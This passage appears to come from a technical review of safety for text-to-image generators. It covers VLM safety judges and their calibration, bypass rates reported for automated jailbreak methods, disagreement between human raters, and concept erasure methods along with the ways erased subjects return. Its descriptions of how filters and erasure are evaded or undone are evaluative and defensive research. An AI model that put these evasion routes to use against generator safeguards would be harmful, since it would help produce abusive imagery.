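A judge can also learn from human labels instead of following a better-worded rule. Li, Shi and colleagues presented one such judge, ImageGuard, in *T2ISafety* (CVPR 2025). Ten annotators labeled 68,000 pictures, most of them AI-generated. Two annotators labeled each picture, and if they disagreed about its safety or category, a third joined them and the majority decided.

ImageGuard receives a picture, a task description and definitions of the categories, and returns an answer such as "unsafe, violence". The researchers started from an open VLM, InternLM-XComposer2, and added layers that direct its attention to the relevant parts of the picture. They also added a training term that pulls each picture's vector towards that of its caption. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the labeled pictures, which raised the F1 from 0.551 to 0.840. The additions brought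 it to 0.860.

On the toxicity part of its own test set, ImageGuard scored 0.779 and GPT-4o scored 0.470. The gap was much smaller on UnsafeBench (0.683 and 0.555) and on the pictures from *Unsafe Diffusion* (0.689 and 0.625). The older MultiHeaded classifier scored 0.942 on the *Unsafe Diffusion* pictures, which come from its own dataset, but 0.500 on UnsafeBench. As with PerspectiveVision, part of a model's lead on its own test set probably comes from the same people having labeled both the test set and the training data.

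### Calibration against people

A judge's score has no fixed meaning until someone compares it with human verdicts, a step called calibration. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote a strict criterion for each kind of harm, revised it after Gemini flagged harmless pictures in trial runs, and then froze it. Members of the research team labeled about 1,300 pictures from several generators as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as harmful. The table gives precision and recall, in that order, for pictures of nudity.

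| Judge | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, calibrated | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.91 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.95 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Q16 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.09 |

On DALL-E 3 images, about two-thirds of NudeNet's flags were correct, but it found only 8% of the violations. InternVL2 found 79%, but about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. OpenAI's own filters had presumably already blocked the most obvious nudity, so the test mostly contained nudity that is hard for software to recognize. NudeNet would miss a smaller share of nude pictures in general.

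Gemini's recall may look better than it is. The researchers selected nudity pictures for labeling based on Gemini's score and took extra ones from the highest band, so violations that Gemini had scored low were less likely to be sampled. Some of its errors may also reflect a difference in rules, because Gemini received a detailed criterion while the annotators received very little guidance.

Gemini did worse on other kinds of harm. These results are for DALL-E 3:

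| Harm | Violations / pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25 / 100 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Self-injury | 19 / 112 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Suicide | 19 / 91 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Graphic violence | 25 / 130 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

About half of Gemini's flags were wrong in each category, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the suicide pictures. These categories depend more on context than nudity does. A red liquid, for example, may be blood or paint depending on what surrounds it.

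Small changes in the threshold can greatly affect precision and recall. On 582 pictures related to sexual content, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut recall from 0.84 to 0.39. Gemini's scores probably cluster around the values described in the criterion, so a small shift in the threshold reclassifies many pictures.

A newer or larger model isn't always a better judge. At a threshold of 0.7, Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Flash on these pictures (0.79 against 0.77), but Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 30% of the violations. GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242 pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error for 261. An operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens to a picture when the judge gives no verdict.

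Leng and colleagues also compared classifiers with human labels before choosing a classifier for their study of generators. Two annotators labeled 400 randomly chosen pictures and resolved their disagreements through discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker matched 59.0% of these labels, the *Unsafe Diffusion* classifier 73.5% and OpenAI's moderation service 89.2%.

The 89.2% agreement rate doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms. The 11% error rate is larger than the eight-point gap between the two diffusion models on the long prompts, so the comparison could change if the errors affected one model more than the other. High agreement on these pictures also doesn't show that implicit harm would be detected reliably. OpenAI's service missed most of it in the tests of hidden messages and picture sequences.

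### Why a correct total can hide wrong verdicts

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are true violations, and each judge has the same precision and recall as it did for nudity in DALL-E 3 images.

| Judge | Pictures flagged | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 12 | 8 | 4 | 92 |
| InternVL2 | 226 | 79 | 147 | 21 |
| Gemini | 104 | 70 | 34 | 30 |

NudeNet catches 8 violations with a precision of 0.67, so it must flag about 12 pictures in all (8/0.67). The same calculation gives about 226 for InternVL2 (79/0.35) and 104 for Gemini (70/0.67).

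Gemini misjudges 64 pictures, but its 34 false alarms nearly cancel out its 30 misses, so the share it labels as violations, 10.4%, is almost exactly right. That may be accurate enough for a researcher who only wants the overall rate. The individual errors still matter to a user whose picture is wrongly blocked and to anyone who trains a new filter on these verdicts.

The assumption that precision carries over is also doubtful. In the labeled DALL-E 3 sample, 53 of 189 pictures (28%) were violations, compared with 10% in the example. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 136, a false positive rate of 13%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 119 of the 900 harmless pictures in the example, bringing its total flags to 189 and its precision to 0.37. However, the sample contained more high-scoring pictures than an ordinary batch would, so Gemini's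 false positive rate on an ordinary batch is probably lower.

### Published bypass rates

A bypass rate is the share of attempts judged to have produced a forbidden picture, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Kharlapenko and colleagues made three pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them was a violation. If each picture independently has a 5% chance of being a violation, counting by prompt instead of by picture raises the rate from 5% to about 14% (1 − 0.95³) with no change in the filter.

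The bypass rate also depends on the judge:

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate, r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate. If a method never produces a violation, p is 0 and the measured rate equals f. In the DALL-E 3 sample, f was about 13% for Gemini and 57% for InternVL2, so even a method that produces no violations could appear to work.

Automated methods make this problem worse when they use a classifier's score to improve their prompts. If the classifier wrongly flags certain harmless pictures, the method can raise its score by producing more of them. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three such methods and rescored the pictures with their calibrated judge. The success rate of one run, apparently on an open generator and not a commercial service, fell from 100% under its own classifier to 0% under the judge. Another fell from 73% of prompts to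 7%.

In the third run, the rate fell from 52% of prompts to 0.3% of pictures, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The three remaining pictures came from at most three of the 33 prompts, which means the rate per prompt fell from 52% to at most 9%.

SneakyPrompt also scored 0% when Kharlapenko and colleagues tested it on DALL-E 3. Improvements in OpenAI's safeguards are a likelier explanation than stricter scoring, because the original study tested DALL-E 2, and the DALL-E 3 score was 0% under SneakyPrompt's own classifier, NudeNet, as well as under human review. SneakyPrompt still reached 100% on an older open model. Some of the other older methods depend on prompts or training data that their creators never released, and the original versions might have done better than the reconstructions tested.

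Commercial filters still let some nudity through. The researchers' automated search produced nudity, confirmed by human reviewers, for up to 13% of prompts on DALL-E 3, 9% on Nano Banana 2 and 3% on GPT-Image-2. With Gemini as the only judge, these rates would have been 24%, 16% and 5%. On DALL-E 3, the reviewers confirmed only about 55% of the prompts that Gemini classified as successes, below its measured precision of 0.67. The confirmed rates may be slightly low, since the reviewers seem to have seen only images that Gemini had flagged.

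The 13% applies to nudity, and rates for other kinds of harm can be higher. For most other categories, the researchers multiplied the rate Gemini reported by Gemini's precision instead of checking every picture. On DALL-E 3, this reduced the rate for hateful pictures from 69.9% to 32.9% (69.9% × 0.47). The correction accounts for false alarms but not for missed violations, and it relies on labels the annotators often disagreed on. The older papers therefore exaggerated how easily their methods get past current filters, though those filters still fail often enough to matter.

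### Measuring agreement between people

Fleiss' kappa, which Qu and colleagues used for UnsafeBench, measures how much more often several raters agree than they would by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the pictures. E is the share expected to agree if raters gave labels at random in the same overall proportions.

Suppose three people label ten pictures as safe or unsafe. They all agree that four are safe and one is unsafe. They split two to one on the other five, with the majority calling three safe and two unsafe. On each split picture, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so A = (5 × 1 + 5 × 1/3)/10 = 0.67. Of the 30 labels, 20 are "safe" and 10 are "unsafe", so E = (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56. Kappa is (0.67 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = 0.25, even though two-thirds of the pairs agree.

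In the study by Kharlapenko and colleagues, kappa between human labelers was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, depending on the generator. For DALL-E 3's other pictures, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. Part of Gemini's low precision on hate may come from the labels, because no judge can match everyone when people disagree about which pictures are hateful.

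Leng and colleagues' two annotators reached an agreement of 0.786 on a version of kappa for two raters. They weren't necessarily more careful than Kharlapenko and colleagues' annotators, who had a "borderline" option and saw extra pictures that were hard to classify. Leng and colleagues' annotators chose between two labels and worked on a random sample.

Kappa also falls when one label is rare. If 95% of labels are "safe", chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so raters who agree 95% of the time would have a kappa of only 0.47. A low kappa doesn't show why raters disagree. They may have made mistakes, read a vague rule differently, or understood the rule and still seen different things in the picture.

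### Raters of different backgrounds

The DIVE dataset shows how raters' backgrounds affect their judgments. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompt-image pairs from the Adversarial Nibbler contest. Participants in that contest had reported hundreds of stereotypes that trained raters almost never confirmed. The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. People from 20 to 30 of these groups rated each pair on a five-point scale for how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought others would find it.

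Overall agreement was 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa. The researchers deliberately chose pairs that earlier raters had disagreed on, so raters would probably agree more on ordinary pictures.

The differences between groups were real but small. A randomly chosen woman had a 0.55 probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen man, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age groups. The differences shrank when raters judged how others would feel. Most disagreement must therefore occur within these groups, and a person's gender or ethnicity is a poor guide to how they will rate a given picture.

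Small average differences can still change verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated one panel of five raters from a single group and another of five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 pairs concerning bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters tended to flag 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel passed. In each category of harm, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that panels of men passed.

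LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma and trained safety raters all missed many of the biased pictures that the DIVE raters considered harmful. The trained raters' misses are partly due to the data selection, which favored pairs that most of them had already passed. The two models had no role in the selection, so their misses are better evidence that they tend to overlook this kind of harm.

A VLM is not yet a good substitute for a diverse panel. Asking Gemma, a small model, to answer as a member of each group raised the correlation between its scores and the group's ratings from 0.02 to only 0.23.

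### Majority vote or recorded disagreement

Majority voting works well when a question has one right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each of three raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of the time. A filter must either block or pass a picture, so someone has to turn the votes into a decision. For nudity and open wounds, the majority vote is usually a reasonable standard.

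A majority vote is a poor standard when only some people can recognize the harm. Suppose one rater in ten would recognize the insult in a picture. With three raters chosen at random, the chance that at least one recognizes it is 27%, but the chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. A majority vote would therefore label the picture safe about 97% of the time, and a test based on that label would count a detector's correct warning as a false alarm.

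Treating a single "unsafe" vote as decisive would instead mislabel harmless pictures as unsafe. If three raters each mistakenly and independently flag 5% of harmless pictures, about 14% of those pictures will get at least one flag. A single vote is therefore a reason to have the picture checked again, preferably by raters who know the code or belong to the group concerned, but it isn't enough to settle the label. A clearer rule can help when raters interpret the old one differently, but outsiders still won't know what an unfamiliar symbol means.

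Benchmarks can publish a majority label for each picture and still keep the annotators' individual votes. They can then report a judge's accuracy separately for pictures with unanimous and split votes. Failure on the unanimous pictures indicates a serious fault in the judge, whereas an error on a split vote may only mean that its answer matched the minority vote. This separation matters most for hate and stereotypes, where the majority label is least reliable.

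Some newer datasets keep disagreements between judges, but many of these are between models. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) trains its guard models to choose among five levels of safety and, for some tasks, to output separate judges' labels as well. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), three models label each picture. If their labels differ, each model labels the picture again after receiving the others' reasons. Three stronger models settle any remaining disagreements by majority vote, and the dataset keeps the vote counts.

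Votes from models reveal some ambiguous cases, but they can't replace votes from people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of samples in a text dataset, and noted that human annotators tend to disagree more. Models trained on similar material may also agree because they miss the same things. To allow for this in their benchmark, Lu and colleagues sent human experts every case on which two models' repeated verdicts differed, and also had people check 300 cases on which all the verdicts matched.

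## Concept erasure and why an erased subject can return

Prompt filters, image classifiers and VLM judges leave the generator unchanged, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Concept erasure avoids this problem by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Most methods stop the model from drawing the erased subject when a user asks for it by name, but later tests have shown that the model can often still draw it.

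### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the subject and no training pictures. It builds on guidance, but trains the model to step away from the prompt's subject instead of towards it:

1. The researchers make two copies of the generator, freeze one and train the other.
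2. The copy in training partly generates a picture of the subject, for example from the prompt "nudity".
3. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt "nudity" and once with an empty prompt.
4. A program combines the two predictions into a target that points away from nudity.
5. Training moves the second copy's prediction for "nudity" towards that target.

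The target is:

target = unprompted − η × (prompted − unprompted)

Both predictions come from the frozen copy, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Training then minimizes the squared distance between the new prediction and the target, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full. In shorter form it is:

‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − target‖²

Here x_t is the unfinished picture at step t, c is the name of the erased subject, and ε_θ is the prediction made by the copy being trained.

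If the unprompted prediction for a single number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted one is 0.3, the subject adds 0.1. With η at 1, the target is therefore 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The copy being trained starts at 0.3, with a squared error of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, and training brings it down towards 0.1. Guidance then magnifies the change. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the original model's result was 0.95, an overshoot towards the subject. If the erased model's unprompted prediction is still 0.2, its result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, an overshoot away from the subject.

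For whole pictures, the aim is to divide each picture's original probability by the probability that it shows the subject, raised to the power η. Suppose two pictures are equally likely at first, and the original model gives one a 90% chance of showing nudity and the other a 10% chance. The second picture becomes nine times as likely as the first if η is 1, and 9³ = 729 times as likely if η is 3.

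The effect also depends on which weights the researchers train. A version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, so it mainly affects prompts that name the subject. ESD-u changes the other layers and affects the subject even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for an artist's style and ESD-u for nudity, because many prompts produce nudity without mentioning it.

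### The first results

To test the erasure of nudity, Gandikota and colleagues used Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts from the creators of Safe Latent Diffusion. The prompts tend to produce nudity, violence, self-harm or shocking scenes, though many contain no explicit words. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures in which the classifier NudeNet found exposed body parts. After erasure with ESD-u, which took only 1,000 small training steps, it produced 134, a fall of 83%. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced 417, although its developers had removed explicit pictures from its training data, an approach that took 150,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

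Stronger erasure removed more nudity but did more damage to pictures of ordinary objects:

| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Fall in accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removed nine more percentage points of nudity and made the damage almost five times as large.

The researchers also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and checked the pictures with an image classifier. On average, it recognized the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but its accuracy on the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Churches were the hardest to erase. The classifier still recognized 54.2% of them, down from 73.8%, because the erasure sometimes removed the crosses and left the building. So a subject with a simple name can still be hard to erase if the name covers many visual features.

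### Other ways to erase a subject

ESD changes the weights gradually, but some methods calculate new cross-attention weights in a single step. A well-known example is Unified Concept Editing (UCE). The developer chooses a harmless replacement for the erased subject, such as "person" for a named politician, and a list of subjects to protect. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, give the quantity that such methods minimize:

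Σ ‖W′τ(e) − Wτ(a)‖² + Σ ‖W′τ(p) − Wτ(p)‖²

W stands for the old weights, W′ for the new ones and τ for the text encoder. The first sum makes the erased word e act like its replacement a. The second keeps each protected word p as it was.

These aims conflict when an erased word and a protected word have similar vectors. For example, suppose every quantity is a single number, W is 2, both words have the vector 1, and the replacement has 0.5. The erased word should then give 2 × 0.5 = 1, while the protected word should give 2 × 1 = 2. No W′ can do both, and the sum (W′ − 1)² + (W′ − 2)² is smallest at W′ = 1.5. Both words then give 1.5, so the erased subject is only half removed and the protected subject is altered by the same amount.

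Other methods target the parts of the network that respond to the subject. ConceptPrune removes individual neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects, so removing it can damage all of them. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the generator's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature usually matches a single idea better than a neuron does. The method suppresses the features linked to the subject and converts the result back into the generator's original form of activity. It then trains one block of the generator to produce this corrected activity without the autoencoder.

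On SDXL-Turbo, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion, this raised the rate of successful erasure by an average of 36.34 percentage points over the best earlier method, across four subjects. The figure applies to pictures made in a single denoising step. Xiahou and colleagues also report gains on two slower generators. Their training method used 46.4% less computation than a version that ran the full denoising process.

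Safe Latent Diffusion and similar methods steer the denoising instead of changing the weights. In simplified form, they subtract a second direction from ordinary guidance:

final = unprompted + α × (prompted − unprompted) − β × (unsafe − unprompted)

The unsafe prediction is the one for a text that describes the unwanted subject. If the unprompted, prompted and unsafe predictions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, and α and β are both 7.5, the result is 0.2 + 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.575, compared with 0.95 without the safeguard.

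A single text can't describe a broad subject such as violence well, so *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses several and steers away from the one closest to the prompt. If none is similar enough, it doesn't steer. A euphemistic prompt could therefore avoid the steering, just as it could get past a prompt filter. Steering also slows every request. Three methods that Xiahou and colleagues timed on SDXL-Turbo added 14% to 126% to the time per image. Anyone running a downloaded model can also leave the steering out.

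### Avoiding a subject and being unable to draw it

Gandikota and colleagues claimed in 2023 that users could not get round ESD even if they had the model's weights. That would be true if the model had lost the ability to draw the subject, but "erased" can also mean something weaker. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two meanings:

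- Avoidance. When the prompt names the subject, the model goes somewhere else, but it could still draw the subject if something other than the usual prompt led it there.
- Removal. The model can no longer produce the subject, whatever the input.

A model's failure to draw the subject when prompted with its name doesn't tell these apart, so Lu and colleagues also searched automatically for inputs that would bring the subject back. In another test, they had the erased models finish pictures that the original model had begun. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased subject, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. The last column shows how often it recognized unrelated subjects.

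| Method | Subject named in the prompt | Input found by search | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

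STEREO searches for inputs that make the model draw the erased subject again, then trains the model to resist them. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the subject more often, then applies the opposite change to the original. Gradient ascent directly trains the model to make pictures of the subject less likely.

All six methods look successful in the first column. The other columns suggest that UCE and ESD mostly produce avoidance, while gradient ascent comes close to removal. The three methods that resisted the search best were also the worst at drawing unrelated subjects, so general damage to the model may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it. The unedited model completed 78% of the half-finished pictures, and the model edited with gradient ascent completed 3.2%. The edited model also scored lower than UCE on unrelated subjects, but the same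 proportional drop from 78% would have left it completing about 54%.

No single test can establish whether a model has lost a subject. The task vector method resisted the search well, but when Lu and colleagues masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the model still filled the gap recognizably. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) looked for starting noise that would lead the generator to a good picture of an erased subject. If the model had truly lost the subject, no likely starting noise should do this. The study found likely starting noise that did, across many erasure methods and kinds of subject.

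### What audits of the internals add

Ring-A-Bell and similar automated prompt tests showed that many models still draw an erased subject when the wording of the prompt changes. But these tests can only prove that a model can still draw the subject. If a search finds nothing, the subject may be gone or the search may have missed the right words.

An audit of the model's internals avoids this problem by leaving the prompt empty. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one that Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2024. The original model makes a picture of the subject, a program partly covers it with noise, and the model with the subject erased removes the noise without text to guide it. A classifier then outputs a confidence score, from 0 to 1, that the restored picture shows the subject.

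Deng and colleagues found that methods designed to resist hostile prompts still scored badly on this audit, and they trace this to which parts of the network the methods change. The cross-attention weights that handle the prompt make up 2.23% of the denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in the larger SDXL. Editing only these weights can cut the link between the word and the picture while leaving most of the network's ability to draw the subject intact.

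Their own method, AVCE, therefore changes two parts of the network:

1. It looks for other text vectors that produce the same subject and combines them into a single target for the erasure.
2. It edits the cross-attention weights, so that the target no longer leads to the subject.
3. It shrinks the self-attention weights, which link different regions of the picture, along the directions that carry the subject's visual pattern.
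4. It then trains both parts in turn and checks that neither makes up for what the other has lost.

Step 3 shrinks the weights along each direction by multiplying them by 1/(1 + κs), where s measures how strongly the subject uses that direction. If κ = 1, a direction with s = 3 keeps a quarter of its strength, and a direction the subject doesn't use (s = 0) stays the same.

The table shows results for erasing nudity from SDXL. The first two columns give the number of body parts NudeNet detected in 4,703 pictures made from I2P prompts, and one picture can contain several. The third column gives the average success rate across three automated prompt tests.

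| Method | All exposed body parts | Female breasts, genitals and buttocks | Prompt tests that revived nudity | Audit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 694 | 238 | 98% | – |
| ESD | 317 | 93 | 85% | 0.87 |
| UCE | 354 | 121 | 85% | 0.84 |
| STEREO | 264 | 82 | 71% | 0.65 |
| AdvUnlearn | 236 | 71 | 72% | 0.72 |
| AVCE | 77 | 29 | 13% | 0.21 |

About two-thirds of NudeNet's detections in the unedited model's pictures were armpits, bellies, feet and men's chests, so the total is a poor measure of nudity. AVCE did best on both the total and the narrower count. The older methods look moderately successful on both counts, but the prompt tests and the audit show that models edited with them could still produce nudity.

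AVCE leads on the audit partly because Deng and colleagues built a similar check into its training. They don't report a score for a model that never learned the subject. Such a model might score above zero, because a partly noised picture still shows some of the original, so it's hard to say whether 0.21 means a remaining trace or none. The team used only one kind of audit and didn't test whether further training would bring the subject back.

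Erasing several subjects at once was much harder for the older methods. When Deng and colleagues erased all ten of the objects that Gandikota and colleagues had erased one at a time, ESD lowered recognition in SDXL only from 87% to 78%, compared with 8% for AVCE. On Flux, a newer generator, none of the eight older methods brought recognition below 75%, while AVCE reached 16%. Most of the older methods date from earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, and other settings might have suited Flux better. Deng and colleagues did run ESD on Flux, though it barely worked. Flux belongs to the same newer class as Stable Diffusion 3, which denoises in a different way, so the claim in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) that ESD is fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 goes too far as a general rule.

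### Why one keyword is a poor target

An erasure that targets one word can miss other descriptions of the same thing. Pham and colleagues added random noise to the text vector for "a photo of Church". At a moderate noise level, a classifier still listed a church among its five best guesses for 91% of the pictures. A whole region of text vectors can therefore produce a church, and training on a single point may not affect the rest of the region.

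The obvious remedy is to train on many prompts that contain the subject, but a model that learns to turn "a garbage truck on a wet street" into something neutral may also learn to avoid wet streets. Pham and colleagues therefore pair each prompt with a version in which only the subject changes. For a named actor, the model learns to treat "the actor waving" as "a person waving". Because both prompts include waving, the training doesn't penalize it.

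They tested this by erasing five objects together. AdvUnlearn, in the last two rows, is a method that trains against hostile prompts.

| Training | Erased objects gone | Other objects still recognized |
|---|---|---|
| ESD with one keyword | 89.1% | 47.0% |
| ESD with varied prompts | 98.7% | 35.0% |
| ESD with paired contexts | 95.4% | 73.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 45.9% |
| AdvUnlearn with paired contexts | 98.8% | 73.2% |

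Varied prompts alone erased slightly more than paired ones, but they did more than twice as much damage to other objects. Pairing helps mainly by protecting those objects.

Paired contexts also made erased subjects harder to recover. In a test that added noise to the text vector, adding paired contexts to AP, another erasure method, lowered an AI judge's score for the presence of the subject from 39.6 to 14.9. Pham and colleagues also tested prompts that evoke copyrighted characters without naming them, and report that the new training suppressed Mario there too. Of these results, this is the closest to euphemistic prompting, because a list of names would not catch such prompts. However, most coded insults lack the fixed appearance and usable name that Mario gives trainers to work with.

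A developer can also use pictures to define the subject, which helps when it is hard to describe in words. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) warns that this can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose. A method that learned a raised-arm salute from photographs might also suppress people hailing taxis.

### Damage to other subjects

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how much erasing one subject affected others and found strong effects only on its near neighbors. This agrees with the small calculation for UCE, in which two words with the same vector had to share the damage.

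Tests on everyday scenes can miss the damage that erasing one subject does to related ones. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, point out that after Barack Obama is erased, a model may draw general scenes as well as before but draw Will Smith badly. They therefore tested models after erasure on 50 other celebrities and 50 other art styles, as well as ordinary captions.

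Their method pushes the erased subject away from its old meaning only up to a set distance, and it keeps a set share of the subject's similarity to a general category. In their example, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "professional" and "street performer" has 0.4. Requiring each to keep 80% of its similarity sets minimums of 0.72 and 0.32. A fixed minimum of 0.5 would be loose for "nurse", and "street performer" could not meet it without changing its meaning. The method gave the best balance between erasure and preservation for celebrities, art styles and characters, but only matched an existing method, DUO, on nudity.

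A broken model can look safe if a test measures only erasure. In the ten-object test by Deng and colleagues, UCE reduced recognition of the erased objects to zero, but only because the edited model could no longer draw coherent pictures of anything. Older diffusion models had also looked safe because their images were damaged.

For implicit harm, damage to closely related subjects matters more than damage to distant ones. Erasing nudity can also degrade images of swimmers, breastfeeding mothers and classical statues, and a developer may accept some of that loss. Erasing an ordinary object because it sometimes carries a coded meaning can degrade all innocent images of that object.

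### How erased subjects return

Further training can bring an erased subject back even when the new training data are unrelated to it. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that observed this after harmless fine-tuning, and conclude that erased subjects are often suppressed rather than removed. One likely reason is that subjects share weights. For example, if an erasure moved a shared weight from 2 to 1.5 and made the model worse at drawing a neighboring subject, later training on that neighbor would tend to move the weight back towards 2, and the erased subject could return.

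This is a serious weakness for open models, because users often fine-tune them. Once a company publishes an erased model's weights, it can no longer control what further training the model gets.

Erasure can also disclose what the developer wanted to hide. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* finds that someone with both the original and the erased weights can identify the erased subjects, and estimate how many there are, within seconds and without making a picture, even if the developer never published a list. This hardly matters for nudity, since everyone expects it to be removed. But if a developer erased the faces of people who had asked for protection, publishing the model could reveal who they were.

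### Auditing a model without generating images

Users can also teach a model a forbidden subject that it never learned well. They usually do this with an adaptor, a small, easily shared file that specializes a published generator. Hosting sites such as CivitAI need to find harmful adaptors, but the usual test is to generate pictures and look at them. For child sexual abuse material, generating the pictures is a crime in the United States, whatever the purpose.

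*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between MIT, Boston University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, describes a way around this problem. WebWire reported on it in July 2026 in *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The method feeds random noise to a generator with the adaptor attached and records the activity inside the network, without using a prompt or ever turning the result into a picture. A simple classifier then compares the average activity with that of adaptors whose purpose is already known.

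The researchers tested the method on adaptors for three generators. Authorized organizations kept the illegal adaptors, and the researchers never held or made any illegal images.

| Generator | Illegal adaptors tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 |
| Flux | 74 | 74 |

WebWire describes this as 100% accuracy, but the 100% is recall. The method also flagged some adaptors that were not known to be illegal. It wrongly flagged under 1% of adaptors trained on ordinary pictures for the two Stable Diffusion models, and about 4% for Flux. Some of the flagged adaptors for adult pornography may have been trained on illegal data, so those flags may not all be mistakes.

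The samples are small. If the method missed 15% of illegal adaptors, it would still have a 5% chance of catching all 18 in the first row. If it missed 4%, it would have about the same chance of catching all 74 in the last row. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results don't amount to near-perfect detection in real use. At a false positive rate of 1%, a site that screened 100,000 ordinary adaptors would also wrongly flag 1,000 of them, which people would then have to review.

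The test checks whether someone trained an adaptor directly on illegal images, not whether a model can produce them, so it may miss a harmful ability that arises when someone combines several adaptors. Hosting sites can still run it before they publish an adaptor. CivitAI uses a form of concept erasure in its own image tool, but that doesn't help it find harmful adaptors that users upload, and it has had to rely on reports to find those.

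### Why implied harm is harder to erase

Nearly all of these experiments erase nudity, objects, famous people or art styles, which anyone can point to in a picture. There is a good argument that erasure suits such explicit subjects better than implicit harm:

1. An erasure method needs a target, which may be a word, a set of example pictures or a group of internal features.
2. Explicit harm usually provides one, such as nudity or a swastika.
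3. Implicit harm often provides none, because it depends on a code, a combination or a fact outside the picture.
4. The elements that carry an implied message also appear in innocent pictures, so erasing them would do a lot of damage.

A developer could erase the number 88, but the model would then fail to draw it on football shirts and birthday cakes. Among related concepts, other numbers would probably suffer the most damage. The sequence of scattered pills, an empty bottle and a man lying down is harder to prevent, because the generator may make the three pictures in separate requests. Any change to its ability to draw pills that removed the suggestion of suicide would also spoil pictures of pharmacies.

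Erasure is even less suited to preventing images made without consent, with a partial exception for named people. A developer can erase a named person, as several of these studies did with celebrities. This may prevent fakes made from text, but only for people whose names the model has learned. It does little for a private person whose photograph a user uploads for editing, because the photograph supplies the face.

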